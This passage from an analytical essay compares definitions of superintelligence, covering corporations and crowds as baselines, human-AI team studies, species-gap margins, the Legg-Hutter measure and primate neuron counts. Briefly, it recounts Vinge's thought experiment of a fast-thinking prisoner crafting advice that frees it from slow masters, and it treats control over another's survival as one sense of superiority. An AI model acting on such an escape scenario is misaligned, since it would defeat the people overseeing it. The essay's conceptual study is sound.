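One of Weyl's examples was kaizen, a Japanese system of continuous improvement in factories. Managers gave line workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, which helped them improve their own steps without having to understand the whole car. Weyl also judges intelligence in an unusual way, less by whether a system completes tasks as a human would than by whether it monitors itself and responds to new information by some internal logic. A religion that has adapted for two thousand years does well by that standard, whether or not it could design a vaccine.

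*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a forum essay, makes the claim more directly and counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation. It argues that organisations are intelligent because economists can model them as having preferences and because they are powerful at achieving their goals. Luke Muehlhauser replied that organisations are less versatile than people. He said a corporation would be weird if it were better than even the median human at everything humans do, including composing music and writing novels.

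A rich enough company could hire a composer and a novelist, so I don't think versatility alone determines whether a company is superintelligent. But the company would then write music about as well as its composer, and to be superintelligent it would have to do much better.

In his reply, in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes tasks that people can divide up from tasks they can't. He grants that corporations are superhuman compared with an individual on tasks that many people can do in parallel. Boeing's best possible airliner, for example, would be far better than anything one Boeing engineer could design. He thinks corporations range from below human level to the level of a very capable human on tasks that don't divide well. A team of decent StarCraft players sharing control of one army, for instance, would lose to a single very good player.

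Yudkowsky also lists ways he expects advanced AI to differ from corporations. A corporation's plans come from human minds, so other humans can usually work out what it might do. Outsiders can also spot errors in its predictions, except perhaps in a few areas where it runs an internal prediction market, in which employees bet on what will happen. A corporation could therefore be easier to anticipate than a superintelligence, even if it has far more total ability than any person.

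He cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played the World, a team of more than 50,000 people who chose its moves by vote over the internet. They had a day for each move, advice from several strong young players and a forum for sharing analysis. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

This counts against the idea that a large enough group is automatically smarter than its members. It also complicates Yudkowsky's division, because chess analysis can be partly split among people. One person can study a knight move while another studies a pawn move, and the World's players did a great deal of this. But they had to choose a single move by vote, and the vote of someone who had found the right answer counted no more than the vote of someone who hadn't looked. The 143,000 people who drew with Magnus Carlsen in 2025 did better, but they also failed to beat the best individual.

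Under the ideal-group rule that Genewein and colleagues use, humanity's standard at chess is at least Kasparov's, because a well-coordinated group that includes him can let him choose every move. In the 1999 match, the World played without its best player and chose moves by a crude voting system. The match is therefore good evidence of how real crowds perform, but much weaker evidence of what a civilisation could achieve if it organised itself well.

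How much a group gains from extra members affects every baseline in this section. Suppose that n experts produce n^a times as much as one expert. If a is 1, a group of 10,000 produces 10,000 times as much as one expert. If a is 0.5, it produces only 100 times as much, and if a is 0.25, only ten times. In the last case, an AI equal to a few dozen experts working separately would produce more than the whole group.

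A participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion claimed that science is even less efficient than this. Using four lists of significant advances, he calculated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about as much, which would mean that total output stayed flat and *a* is near zero. He blamed organisation, saying that nobody can read or even notice most of what other scientists publish.

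Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the first prize-winning experiments were fairly simple, but that a few years later a publishable result required stacking large, flawless sheets of two materials, attaching wires at exact points and destroying the surface underneath. This participant also asked whether science would progress as fast today with as few scientists as in 1700. That seems very unlikely, which counts against the idea that extra scientists add nothing. The original calculation was informal, and a count of famous discoveries may miss the many smaller results on which each now depends. We can't use the calculation to determine the value of a, but it shows why "tens of thousands of experts" would be a much weaker opponent if the experts coordinated as badly as real scientists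 do.

Whether companies count as superintelligent therefore depends on the comparison. According to AISafety.info, they are superintelligent only "in a limited sense". Boeing is far better than any individual at designing airliners, but it doesn't meet the Google DeepMind threshold, which uses a group the size of a large corporation as its baseline. Humanity as a whole is at least as good as the best individual at everything, because it includes that individual. But it may be barely better than Carlsen at chess, in which case it would not meet I. J. Good's definition, which requires a wide margin in every field.

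Another participant in the reading group asked why companies haven't set off an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement makes the next one easier. If reaching a superhuman level is enough to start one, large organisations should have started one already. The participant thought it wouldn't be hard to explain why AI is different, but that anyone predicting an explosion should explain it. Genewein and colleagues offer one possible explanation in their list of the advantages of digital minds. An AI developer can copy a system along with everything it has learned, whereas a company that wants another engineer like its best one has to spend decades educating someone who might not be as good. Copying gives AI a faster way to improve, but this advantage comes from being software and has little to do with passing any particular baseline.

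### A baseline that moves

People become more capable as their tools improve, and AI is one of those tools. People who have an AI can do at least as well as the AI alone by accepting its answers, as a grandmaster can play the moves a chess engine suggests. If the baseline is people with every tool available to them, then no AI can exceed humans at anything. Genewein and colleagues say this result is clearly against the spirit of their terms.

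Their solution is to freeze the humans' technology at an earlier date, as Bostrom also did for his curve. Forecasters can then estimate when AI will pass the threshold without also having to predict how people will change. But the comparison becomes less useful as time passes. By 2060 it might matter very little whether an AI could beat a research field from 2010, because every serious competitor would have better tools than that field had. The test is also impossible to run, since nobody can now recruit 10,000 experts whose knowledge stops at 2010.

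A second approach lets the humans use AI. In a 2025 podcast interview, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman suggested defining superintelligence as a system that would do a better job than any person, even one with AI assistance, as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large scientific laboratory. This baseline is closer to the competition that people will actually face, but it doesn't specify which AI the person may use, and that choice can decide the result.

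The third approach removes the separate human competitor. Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence as the point at which an AI alone and the same AI with a large group of humans perform virtually identically. They call this "human obsolescence". In the notation used earlier for chess, where P(H+A) is the performance of humans and AI together, the test is whether:

- P(H+A) − P(A) ≈ 0

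Some invented scores show how much the choice matters. Suppose that all the competitors work on the same set of research problems.

| Competitor | Score |
|---|---|
| Experts with 2010 technology | 100 |
| Experts with last year's AI | 300 |
| New AI alone | 400 |
| Experts with the new AI | 420 |

How the new AI compares with humans on a given day depends on the baseline. It scores four times as high as the humans in the frozen baseline and a third higher than experts using last year's AI. But it scores 20 points lower than experts who can use the new AI too, so humans are not yet obsolete.

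Genewein and colleagues reject human obsolescence as their definition for two reasons. It may set a much higher threshold than the frozen baseline, because people might still add something to an AI that was already far beyond any human group. It also makes it easy to forget that someone still has to use the AI to produce things people find worthwhile, even if humans can no longer improve its thinking.

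Human obsolescence is also a poor measure of how far ahead of humans an AI is, though it is useful for deciding whether human help is worth paying for. Humans and an AI could each score 90 on the same problems and make the same mistakes, so that combining them gained nothing. The AI would then pass the test without being any better than the humans. Conversely, an AI that vastly outperformed everyone in most of science could fail because people still improved its work in one large field.

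I think the frozen baseline is the best of these for defining superintelligence, because it allows a margin and keeps the word's meaning the same from year to year. The second approach is better for asking whether people could still compete with an AI, but it requires naming the AI that those people have.

### Whether people still add anything

Experiments on human-AI teams are directly relevant to the last two approaches. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the teams outperformed humans working alone but fell short of the stronger partner working alone by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small but not negligible gap.

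Within that average, adding the AI tended to help when the humans alone did better than the AI alone, but adding the human tended to make the results worse when the AI did better. Teams did worse mainly on tasks that involved choosing between options, such as judging whether a review was fake, and did better on tasks that involved creating something. These losses suggest that people often don't know when to trust the AI.

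In a more recent medical trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors difficult cases and asked how they would manage the patients. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. The trial doesn't settle whether humans are obsolete on this kind of task, because the uncertainty was large enough that the doctors could have been adding several points to GPT-4's score or subtracting even more.

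People without medical training did far worse. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Working alone from the full scenarios, the language models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Those using the models often left out important details when describing the problem, and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion. Because the AI got all its information about the case from the person, that person was much harder to work around than a partner who only has the final say.

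All these experiments used models that are now well out of date. Better models would probably leave people less to add on short, well-defined tasks like these, as happened in chess. Large research projects may be different, because a team of experts can leave an AI to do the parts where it is stronger and do the rest themselves. That only helps if the experts can tell which parts are which, and the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found suggest that this is difficult even on small tasks.

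## Another species as the measure of the gap

Some definitions keep humans as the baseline but use another species to set the margin, so the AI must be as far ahead of us as we are ahead of a mouse, an elephant or a chimpanzee. Most people can picture such a gap, but it sets a threshold only if somebody can work out how far ahead of that species we are.

### Mice, elephants and a speeded-up dog

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, examined I. J. Good's argument that machines more intelligent than people would design machines more intelligent still. He separated three levels:

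- AI: at least as intelligent as an average human
- AI+: more intelligent than the most intelligent human
- AI++: ahead of the most intelligent human by at least the distance between that human and a mouse

Chalmers treats AI++ as another name for superintelligence. The mouse in his definition is only an example, and his later reply to commentators describes superintelligence as far above human levels without naming an animal. He measures from current human standards, so future people with brain implants wouldn't raise the threshold. If they were intelligent enough, they would count as AI+. He also separates speed from intelligence, so a machine that thinks the same thoughts faster is no more intelligent by his definition.

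Write H for the most intelligent human's score, A for the animal's and S for the score at which superintelligence begins:

- S = H + (H − A) = 2H − A

Nobody has real values for H and A, but Scott Alexander's two invented scales show how much the choice of animal can matter. One scale spreads humans widely and the other puts them close together. Neither includes a mouse, so the table uses a rat instead. The last column treats the gap as a ratio, so the AI must exceed Einstein by the same factor by which Einstein exceeds the animal.

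| Scale | Animal | Threshold, gap as a difference | Threshold, gap as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide human range (Einstein 200) | Rat (10) | 390 | 4,000 |
| Wide human range (Einstein 200) | Chimpanzee (30) | 370 | 1,333 |
| Narrow human range (Einstein 100) | Rat (30) | 170 | 333 |
| Narrow human range (Einstein 100) | Chimpanzee (60) | 140 | 167 |

If we measure the gap on the narrow scale as a difference, an AI that starts level with Einstein and gains two points a year takes 20 years to become superintelligent by the chimpanzee standard and 35 by the rat standard. If we measure it as a ratio, the same AI takes about 33 years by the chimpanzee standard and 117 by the rat standard.

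Choosing a less intelligent animal raises the threshold under both rules. If no animal can score below zero, the difference rule never sets the threshold above twice the best human's score. Under the ratio rule, the threshold grows without limit as the animal's score approaches zero.

Nick Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent, according to *Quality superintelligence*, a forum encyclopaedia entry by Pablo and Leo. He contrasts this with a "speed superintelligence", which does what a person does, but faster. He compares the size of the qualitative gap to our superiority over elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees. These animals have different talents, so the human lead over them probably differs from task to task, and an AI could match our lead over one without matching our lead over another.

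According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, but it needn't be better or faster at the things people can do. This is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's general definition, which requires a large lead in virtually all domains. An AI with one extraordinary talent and otherwise ordinary abilities would have the qualitative advantage but not the breadth that Bostrom's definition requires.

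Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) made a similar distinction two decades earlier. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs faster. To show how much speed alone could achieve, Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. In one week of the masters' time, the prisoner would have about 19,000 years to devise advice that would help the masters but also set the prisoner free.

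Vinge's "strong superhumanity" would differ from a human mind in more than speed. He admitted that he couldn't say precisely what it would be like, and used a dog as an illustration, asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" A dog's mind running at a million times normal speed would live those years in less than nine hours, but it seems unlikely to gain any human insight. Vinge added that it might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first.

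The dog illustrates a difference in kind, whereas Chalmers's mouse sets a margin. Replacing the dog with a chimpanzee would make the answer less obvious but wouldn't move any threshold. Vinge's own account of the human advantage also makes speed and quality hard to separate, because it describes a new ability, a kind of imagination, whose benefit is time saved. He thought people outdo other animals by running "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does.

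### Four meanings of "strongly superintelligent"

These definitions pick out different features of the gap between people and animals. When someone claims that X is strongly superintelligent relative to Y, they could mean at least four things:

- Margin: X outperforms Y by a wide margin on nearly all cognitive tasks.
- Reach: X solves problems that Y could never solve in any amount of time.
- Opacity: Y cannot understand what X does.
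- Control: X decides what happens to Y, including whether Y survives.

All four seem to hold between people and chimpanzees today, so it is easy to switch from one to another without noticing. In other comparisons, only some of them hold.

| X compared with Y | Margin | Reach | Opacity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human and chimpanzee | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes as species, not one against one |
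| Human of 100,000 years ago and chimpanzee | Probably | Yes over many generations | Partly | No |
| Human raised without culture and chimpanzee | Unclear | Only with teaching | Slightly | No |
| Modern state and medieval state | Yes | No | At first | Mostly |

A modern adult outperforms a chimpanzee at almost anything a school or an employer would test. Presumably, no number of chimpanzees could ever calculate a satellite's orbit unless they evolved into something else. A chimpanzee can understand that a person is reaching for a banana, but not that the person is signing a permit to log the forest. Individual people have these advantages, but control over chimpanzees belongs to humanity and its institutions. Governments and companies can destroy or protect the forests where chimpanzees live, while an unarmed person alone with a hostile adult chimpanzee is in serious danger.

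People who lived 100,000 years ago had fire and stone tools, and their brains were probably much like ours. But they had no control over the fate of chimpanzees as a species, because humans were few and could not clear forests on a large scale. Humanity later acquired that power mainly by accumulating knowledge and growing in number. If strong superintelligence means control, our species became strongly superintelligent relative to chimpanzees recently, perhaps without any large change in individual ability.

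The same case shows that "any amount of time" is ambiguous. None of these early humans could have calculated an orbit within one lifetime. Their descendants did it after roughly a hundred thousand years of passing on what they learned, while the descendants of chimpanzees living at the same time did not. Early humans therefore had reach if Y and X both get unlimited generations, but very little if each gets only one lifetime.

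A human raised without culture is harder to judge, since nobody could ethically run the experiment. Real children who grew up in isolation also suffered neglect, which can damage anyone's development. A healthy person whose carers provided food and affection but no language, tools or lessons might do worse than a wild chimpanzee at finding food in a forest, partly because the chimpanzee has learned from its mother. A fair comparison would have to isolate the chimpanzee as well. The person would almost certainly not invent arithmetic, but most people can learn arithmetic and then algebra with lessons, so this person could potentially achieve much more with teaching than alone.

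Comparing a modern state with a medieval one separates margin from reach most clearly. The modern state would outperform the medieval one in medicine, engineering, navigation and record-keeping, and could probably destroy its army within days. But people in the year 1300 had much the same brains as people today, and their successors solved the problems that they couldn't. The modern state therefore has margin but not reach. Its machines would baffle medieval visitors at first, but some of those visitors could learn to build them. The modern state would be likely, but not certain, to control the medieval one, since modern states have lost wars to much poorer opponents who knew the terrain and kept fighting.

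One party can also control another without being more intelligent. A prison guard, for example, decides when a brilliant prisoner eats. In Vinge's story, the slow masters have this kind of control at the start. The fast prisoner gains the advantage by having more time to think, but solves only problems that the masters could also have solved eventually.

A less intelligent agent may understand some things about a more intelligent one but not others. A grandmaster knows that a chess engine is trying to win but may not understand why it moved a rook. A chimpanzee may learn that people with guns are dangerous without understanding the gun or why they are hunting. Following a method, guessing a goal and predicting an outcome are separate abilities, and the more intelligent agent is completely opaque only to an opponent that can do none of them.

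Reach has a more technical difficulty. If an AI is an ordinary computer program, a person who had the program written out could carry out its steps with paper and pencil and eventually produce any answer that the AI produces. Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room* makes this point using the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The essay estimates that working by hand would probably be a quadrillion times slower, in which case one second of the AI's work would take a person about 32 million years.

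The person with the pencil would have the answer without understanding it, so here too an answer can be within someone's reach and still be opaque to them. A more serious problem is that if "any amount of time" is literal and someone supplies the program, no ordinary AI could have greater reach than humans. The same argument doesn't apply to our lead over chimpanzees, because they can't follow written programs. To be useful for AI, reach needs a time limit, such as a century, and must exclude answers that people get by working through the AI's own program by hand. *Superintelligence 5* already implies such limits by describing Bostrom's tasks as ones that humans "just can't" do in practice.

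Bostrom also separates what a system can do itself, its "direct reach", from what it can do by building another system, its "indirect reach". He thinks speed, collective and quality superintelligences could all eventually create one another, so their indirect reach is the same. Humans who can build a superintelligence can therefore indirectly reach every problem it can solve. If that counts as solving the problems ourselves, AI can't be strongly superintelligent relative to its makers in this sense, however capable it is.

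Most current AI achievements are evidence of margin. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Human programmers could do the same job with more time. Margin is the closest of the four to the usual definitions of superintelligence, which are based on task performance. Reach and opacity need their own evidence, and control is a poor measure of intelligence because it depends so much on numbers, weapons and who already holds power.

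### Why a ranking isn't enough

Margin still needs a size. "The AI is ahead of us, and we are ahead of chimpanzees" requires only a ranking. "The AI is as far ahead of us as we are ahead of chimpanzees" also requires the two gaps to be comparable. With C for the chimpanzee's score and X for the AI's, the claim is:

- X − H = H − C

The Mohs scale ranks minerals by which ones scratch which, so its numbers show the order of hardness but not the size of the gaps. Topaz is 8, corundum (the mineral in rubies) is 9 and diamond is 10, but the difference in measured hardness is much larger between corundum and diamond than between topaz and corundum.

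A ranking of minds also gives only their order, not the size of the gaps between them. Scores of 1 for chimpanzees, 2 for humans and 3 for an AI make the two gaps equal. Scores of 1, 2 and 50 keep the same order but make the AI's lead over us 48 times as large as our lead over chimpanzees, while scores of 1, 49 and 50 make it 1/48 as large. The order alone gives us no reason to choose one set of scores over another.

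Even with a proper scale, we have to choose whether to compare differences or ratios. If chimpanzees score 1 and humans score 10, an AI that scores 19 is 9 points above us, just as we are 9 points above chimpanzees. But it scores less than twice what we do, and would need 100 to match our tenfold lead over chimpanzees. Ratios also require a true zero, which Celsius lacks, so a 20°C day is 10 degrees warmer than a 10°C day but not twice as hot. *Superintelligence 5* remarks that it isn't obvious how to multiply the quality of intelligence by a particular factor. Speed is easier to multiply, since a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time.

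Writers compare gaps in intelligence anyway. Yudkowsky draws a line from the village idiot to Einstein, and Bostrom writes that, in a less parochial view, a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds" (from his book, as quoted on organism.earth).

Chalmers wrote that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. Taking a logarithm turns steady multiplication into steady addition, and taking the logarithm again makes each addition smaller than the last. He proposed considering only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions about intelligence. That works if people share those intuitions, but Yudkowsky and Hofstadter disagreed about where to put Einstein on the same scale.

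Once there is a scale with meaningful ratios, the size of the margin matters a great deal. Chalmers suggested that AI++ might require 100 times human intelligence. If every generation of AI designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, reaching that level from human level takes 49 generations, while reaching twice human intelligence takes only eight. He also considered diminishing returns, in which a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if that pattern continued forever, intelligence would rise only about 21% above its starting point, so an AI+ could keep improving without ever becoming an AI++.

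Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. But he was inclined to doubt that returns would diminish, because small differences in design ability among people seem to have large effects. His example was Alan Turing, who helped design the computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that would, in principle, give every mind a score on one scale. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as:

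- Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does next from everything it has observed so far. An environment μ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze with food at the end. E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, and is unrelated to the conditions K of a comparison. Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

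The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment with a two-bit program has a weight of 1/4, and one with a five-bit program has a weight of 1/32. An agent that collects 0.6 of the possible reward in the simpler environment and 0.1 in the other adds 0.6/4 + 0.1/32, or about 0.153, to its intelligence score. The weights sum to at most 1, so no agent's score can exceed 1.

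The measure applies to chimpanzees, humans and machines in the same way, without starting from a list of things that humans happen to be good at. Its scores can also be subtracted, so "as far above us as we are above chimpanzees" has a definite meaning. But it might be impossible for an AI to be that far above us. If chimpanzees scored 0.2 and humans 0.7, the AI would need 1.2, which is more than the maximum.

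Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program for an environment. Researchers can only approximate them by choosing a sample of environments, and that choice affects the result.

Program lengths also depend on the programming language. Suppose a second agent collects 0.4 of the reward in the simpler environment above and 0.9 in the other. Its total is about 0.128, which ranks it below the first agent, at 0.153. In another language, the two-bit program might take five bits and the five-bit program two. The first agent's total then falls to about 0.044 and the second agent's rises to about 0.238, so the ranking reverses. Switching between two languages can change program lengths by only a limited amount, but that amount can be large enough to matter because short programs carry most of the weight.

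The weights also complicate comparisons between species. An environment whose shortest program has 100 bits can add at most about 10^(−30) to an agent's score, and most of the human abilities that interest people are used in far more complex environments. Someone who became much better at chemistry, but at nothing simpler, would barely raise their score. A good general learner would also do well in simple environments, which reduces the problem. Even so, the human lead over chimpanzees might be small by this measure, and nobody knows whether it is.

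Testing an animal is also hard in practice. A program can start afresh in each environment, but a chimpanzee remembers the last one and gets tired. It may also prefer sleep to the fruit offered as a reward, and the measure would count this as a lack of intelligence. Machines are easier to reset and reward, but the formula counts steps rather than seconds, so speeding up a mind would not change its score. This fits Chalmers's separation of speed from intelligence, but it also means that Vinge's prisoner, with 19,000 years to think for every week outside, would score no higher than an ordinary person.

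Legg and Hutter both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.), which describes a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in "Universal AI", a theoretical ideal that gets the highest possible score on the measure but that no real computer could run. The paper describes this endpoint as well understood in theory and uses it as formal grounding. Yet it defines superintelligence by comparison with large groups of human experts. The formula helps to describe a perfect agent, but it is little help in deciding which real system has passed us, or by how much.

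### Uneven abilities

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel define intelligence in nearly the same way as Legg and Hutter, as using information to achieve many goals in many environments. They deny that anyone can turn it into a single number without making arbitrary choices. Scoring a system requires dividing all cognitive work into types of task, weighting each type, measuring the system's performance on each and combining the results. One model built this way might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally reasonable model might give it a very different score.

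An invented example makes the difficulty clear. The scores are out of 100.

| Task | Chimpanzee | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | 5 | 60 | 95 |
| Handling objects | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Finding food in a forest | 80 | 50 | 5 |
| Average, all tasks counting equally | 48 | 63 | 40 |
| Average, reasoning counting for 80% | 18 | 61 | 79 |

With equal weights, the AI is less intelligent than the chimpanzee. If reasoning counts for 80% and the other tasks for 10% each, the AI is more intelligent than the human, even though none of the three minds has changed. Legg and Hutter set the weights with a rule that gives simpler environments more weight. This is more principled than picking numbers by taste, but the rule still depends on the choice of programming language.

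Counting tasks doesn't avoid the problem, because someone who divides mathematics into fifty tasks and treats vision as one has given mathematics fifty times the weight of vision. Most definitions of superintelligence use the phrase "nearly all cognitive tasks", so they depend on a list of tasks that nobody has agreed on.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using humans as the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, so they ask why AI shouldn't be measured against apes instead. People find language easy and abstract logic hard, have a very small working memory, can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and are far worse than dolphins at echolocation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have an even less familiar pattern of strengths and weaknesses, which they call "strange intelligence", and sometimes to show superhuman insight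 and make surprising mistakes in the same field.

If they are right, neither a silly error nor a high score on one kind of test shows whether a system has outstanding general intelligence. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but that doesn't make them human-level in general. Such scores may go along with other abilities in people, but we can't assume that they do in machines. A system could also become superhuman overall without ever resembling a human. If intelligence did have a single scale, an improving AI would have to pass through the human score at some point, but abilities that we lack could make up for those that it lacks.

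Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this criticism. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, another page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No". They grant that more hardware won't always produce a smarter AI, that intelligence won't always bring power, and that progress can run into bottlenecks. But animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and Yudkowsky and Soares still see a clear, qualitative gap between chimpanzees and people. They conclude that AI could likewise surpass people, whatever its limits and complications.

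The reply is right about ranking. If one mind scores higher than another on every task, it ranks higher under any set of weights, so there is no need to agree on one. If it scores higher on all but a few tasks, only weights concentrated on those exceptions can reverse the order. In the table, the human ranks above the chimpanzee under both averages, and would fall behind only if finding food in a forest counted for a great deal. We could likewise clearly rank a sufficiently broad superintelligence above us without a scale.

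Humans lead chimpanzees under nearly every weighting, and some AI would lead humans under nearly every weighting, but this doesn't show whether the two leads are equal. The authors also point out that human intelligence, for all its limits, put us on the moon. That took a modern industrial state and thousands of years of inherited knowledge, and people of 100,000 years ago could not have done it. The example alone therefore doesn't separate the contribution of an individual mind from that of a civilisation.

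Chalmers offers a way to drop general intelligence from the argument altogether. He replaces it with two specific capacities. G is one that improves itself, such as programming ability, where better programmers can create better programmers. H is one that people care about for other reasons, such as some kind of reasoning. He then considers two ways in which H might follow G. For any systems a and b of the relevant kind:

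- Strict tracking: whenever G(a) > G(b), H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b)
- Loose tracking: for every level of H, there is some level of G above which every system has more H than that

Under strict tracking, a system with twice the programming ability has at least twice the reasoning ability. Loose tracking means only that enough programming ability will eventually bring any given level of reasoning ability. His argument requires only loose tracking between G and H, but strict tracking between G and the capacity to create systems with G, so that each generation can improve on the last by at least the same factor. He admits that the links between capacities are uncertain, and thinks a connection is more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

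This avoids the need to weigh chess against cookery, since each capacity has its own scale. But it still relies on ratios within each scale, and some abilities have no usable ratio between humans and animals. Chimpanzees don't write programs. If their score is zero, we can't divide a human programmer's score by it, so there is no ratio for an AI's lead over us to match. The comparison works only for abilities that both species have, such as remembering where food is, and we can't infer the size of our lead in those abilities from our wide lead in programming or physics.

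## How humans differ from other primates

Estimates of the human lead over chimpanzees vary widely depending on what researchers measure. Humans have about three times as many neurons in their brains, and only humans have developed spaceflight, but human toddlers do no better than chimpanzees on some tests of reasoning.

### Brains

An adult human brain weighs about 1.5 kg, a gorilla's about 0.5 kg and a chimpanzee's about 0.4 kg. But brain weight is a poor guide to ability. A capybara's brain weighs 75 g and a capuchin monkey's 52 g, yet the monkey behaves far more flexibly. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) links this difference to the number of neurons, which is 3.7 billion in the capuchin and 1.6 billion in the capybara.

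Her laboratory counts neurons by turning preserved brain tissue into what she described to Muehlhauser, in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, as a soup. Each brain cell has exactly one nucleus, so researchers stain the loose nuclei, count them in samples under a microscope and multiply up. With N for the number of neurons, the counts for different species fit two rules:

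- primates: brain mass ∝ N^1.056
- rodents: brain mass ∝ N^1.550

Having ten times as many neurons makes a primate brain about 11 times heavier and a rodent brain about 35 times heavier. A rodent brain as heavy as ours would have only 12 billion neurons.

Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain a "linearly scaled-up primate brain" because it has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. The expected number for a 1.5 kg primate brain is 93 billion, and her group counted 86 billion in humans. The match is weaker for individual parts of the brain. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which reasoning and perception depend, has 16 billion neurons, compared with an expected 25 billion. The cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, has 69 billion, compared with an expected 61 billion. The comparison covers only cell numbers and mass, so it does not show whether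 human neurons are connected differently.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | About 0.5 kg | 33 billion (predicted) | About 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | About 0.4 kg | 28 billion (predicted) | 6 to 7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The predictions for whole ape brains come from Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), and the ape cortex figures come from her remarks in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*. *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere* supports the chimpanzee figure with a direct count of 3.7 billion neurons in half of one animal's neocortex, or about 7.4 billion for both halves. The human figure is less certain than it looks. The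 review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies whose averages for the cortex were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, or 1.4 to 2.8 times the chimpanzee count.

An elephant's brain has three times as many neurons as a human's, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex matters more for intelligence than the number in the whole brain. But in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the usual human figure. Unless pilot whales are far more intelligent than anyone has noticed, counting cortical neurons isn't enough to rank species by intelligence.

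Humans might instead have a larger share of their neurons in the prefrontal region, the front part of the cortex, which is important for planning and abstract thought. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) puts about 8% of cortical neurons there in both humans and other primates. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* gives the region nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. The 8% is a share of neurons, while the larger figures are shares of the neocortex itself, and anatomists also disagree about where the region ends. Humans have 16 billion cortical neurons and chimpanzees have 7.4 billion, so if the prefrontal share is the same in both, humans have about 2.2 times as many prefrontal neurons. The ratio rises to nearly four if the shares are 30% and 17% and neurons are spread evenly through the cortex.

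These ratios don't measure how much more intelligent humans are. Herculano-Houzel notes that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons, but she warns against concluding that the two gaps in ability are equal. Neurons work in combination, so abilities might grow much faster than the number of neurons, or appear only above some threshold. This is speculation, because nobody has measured the relationship.

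Her estimates from fossil skulls also show that the number of neurons explains little by itself. She estimates that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, an earlier human species, had 76 to 90 billion neurons, which is within the modern range. Yet neither farmed or built cities, and our own species didn't either for most of its history.

### The same tests for apes and children

In the largest direct comparison of individuals, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*). Some tests concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward hidden under a moving cup, picking the larger of two quantities or raking in a reward with a stick. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze, using a person's pointing to find a reward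 or copying a demonstrated way to get food or a toy out of a tube.

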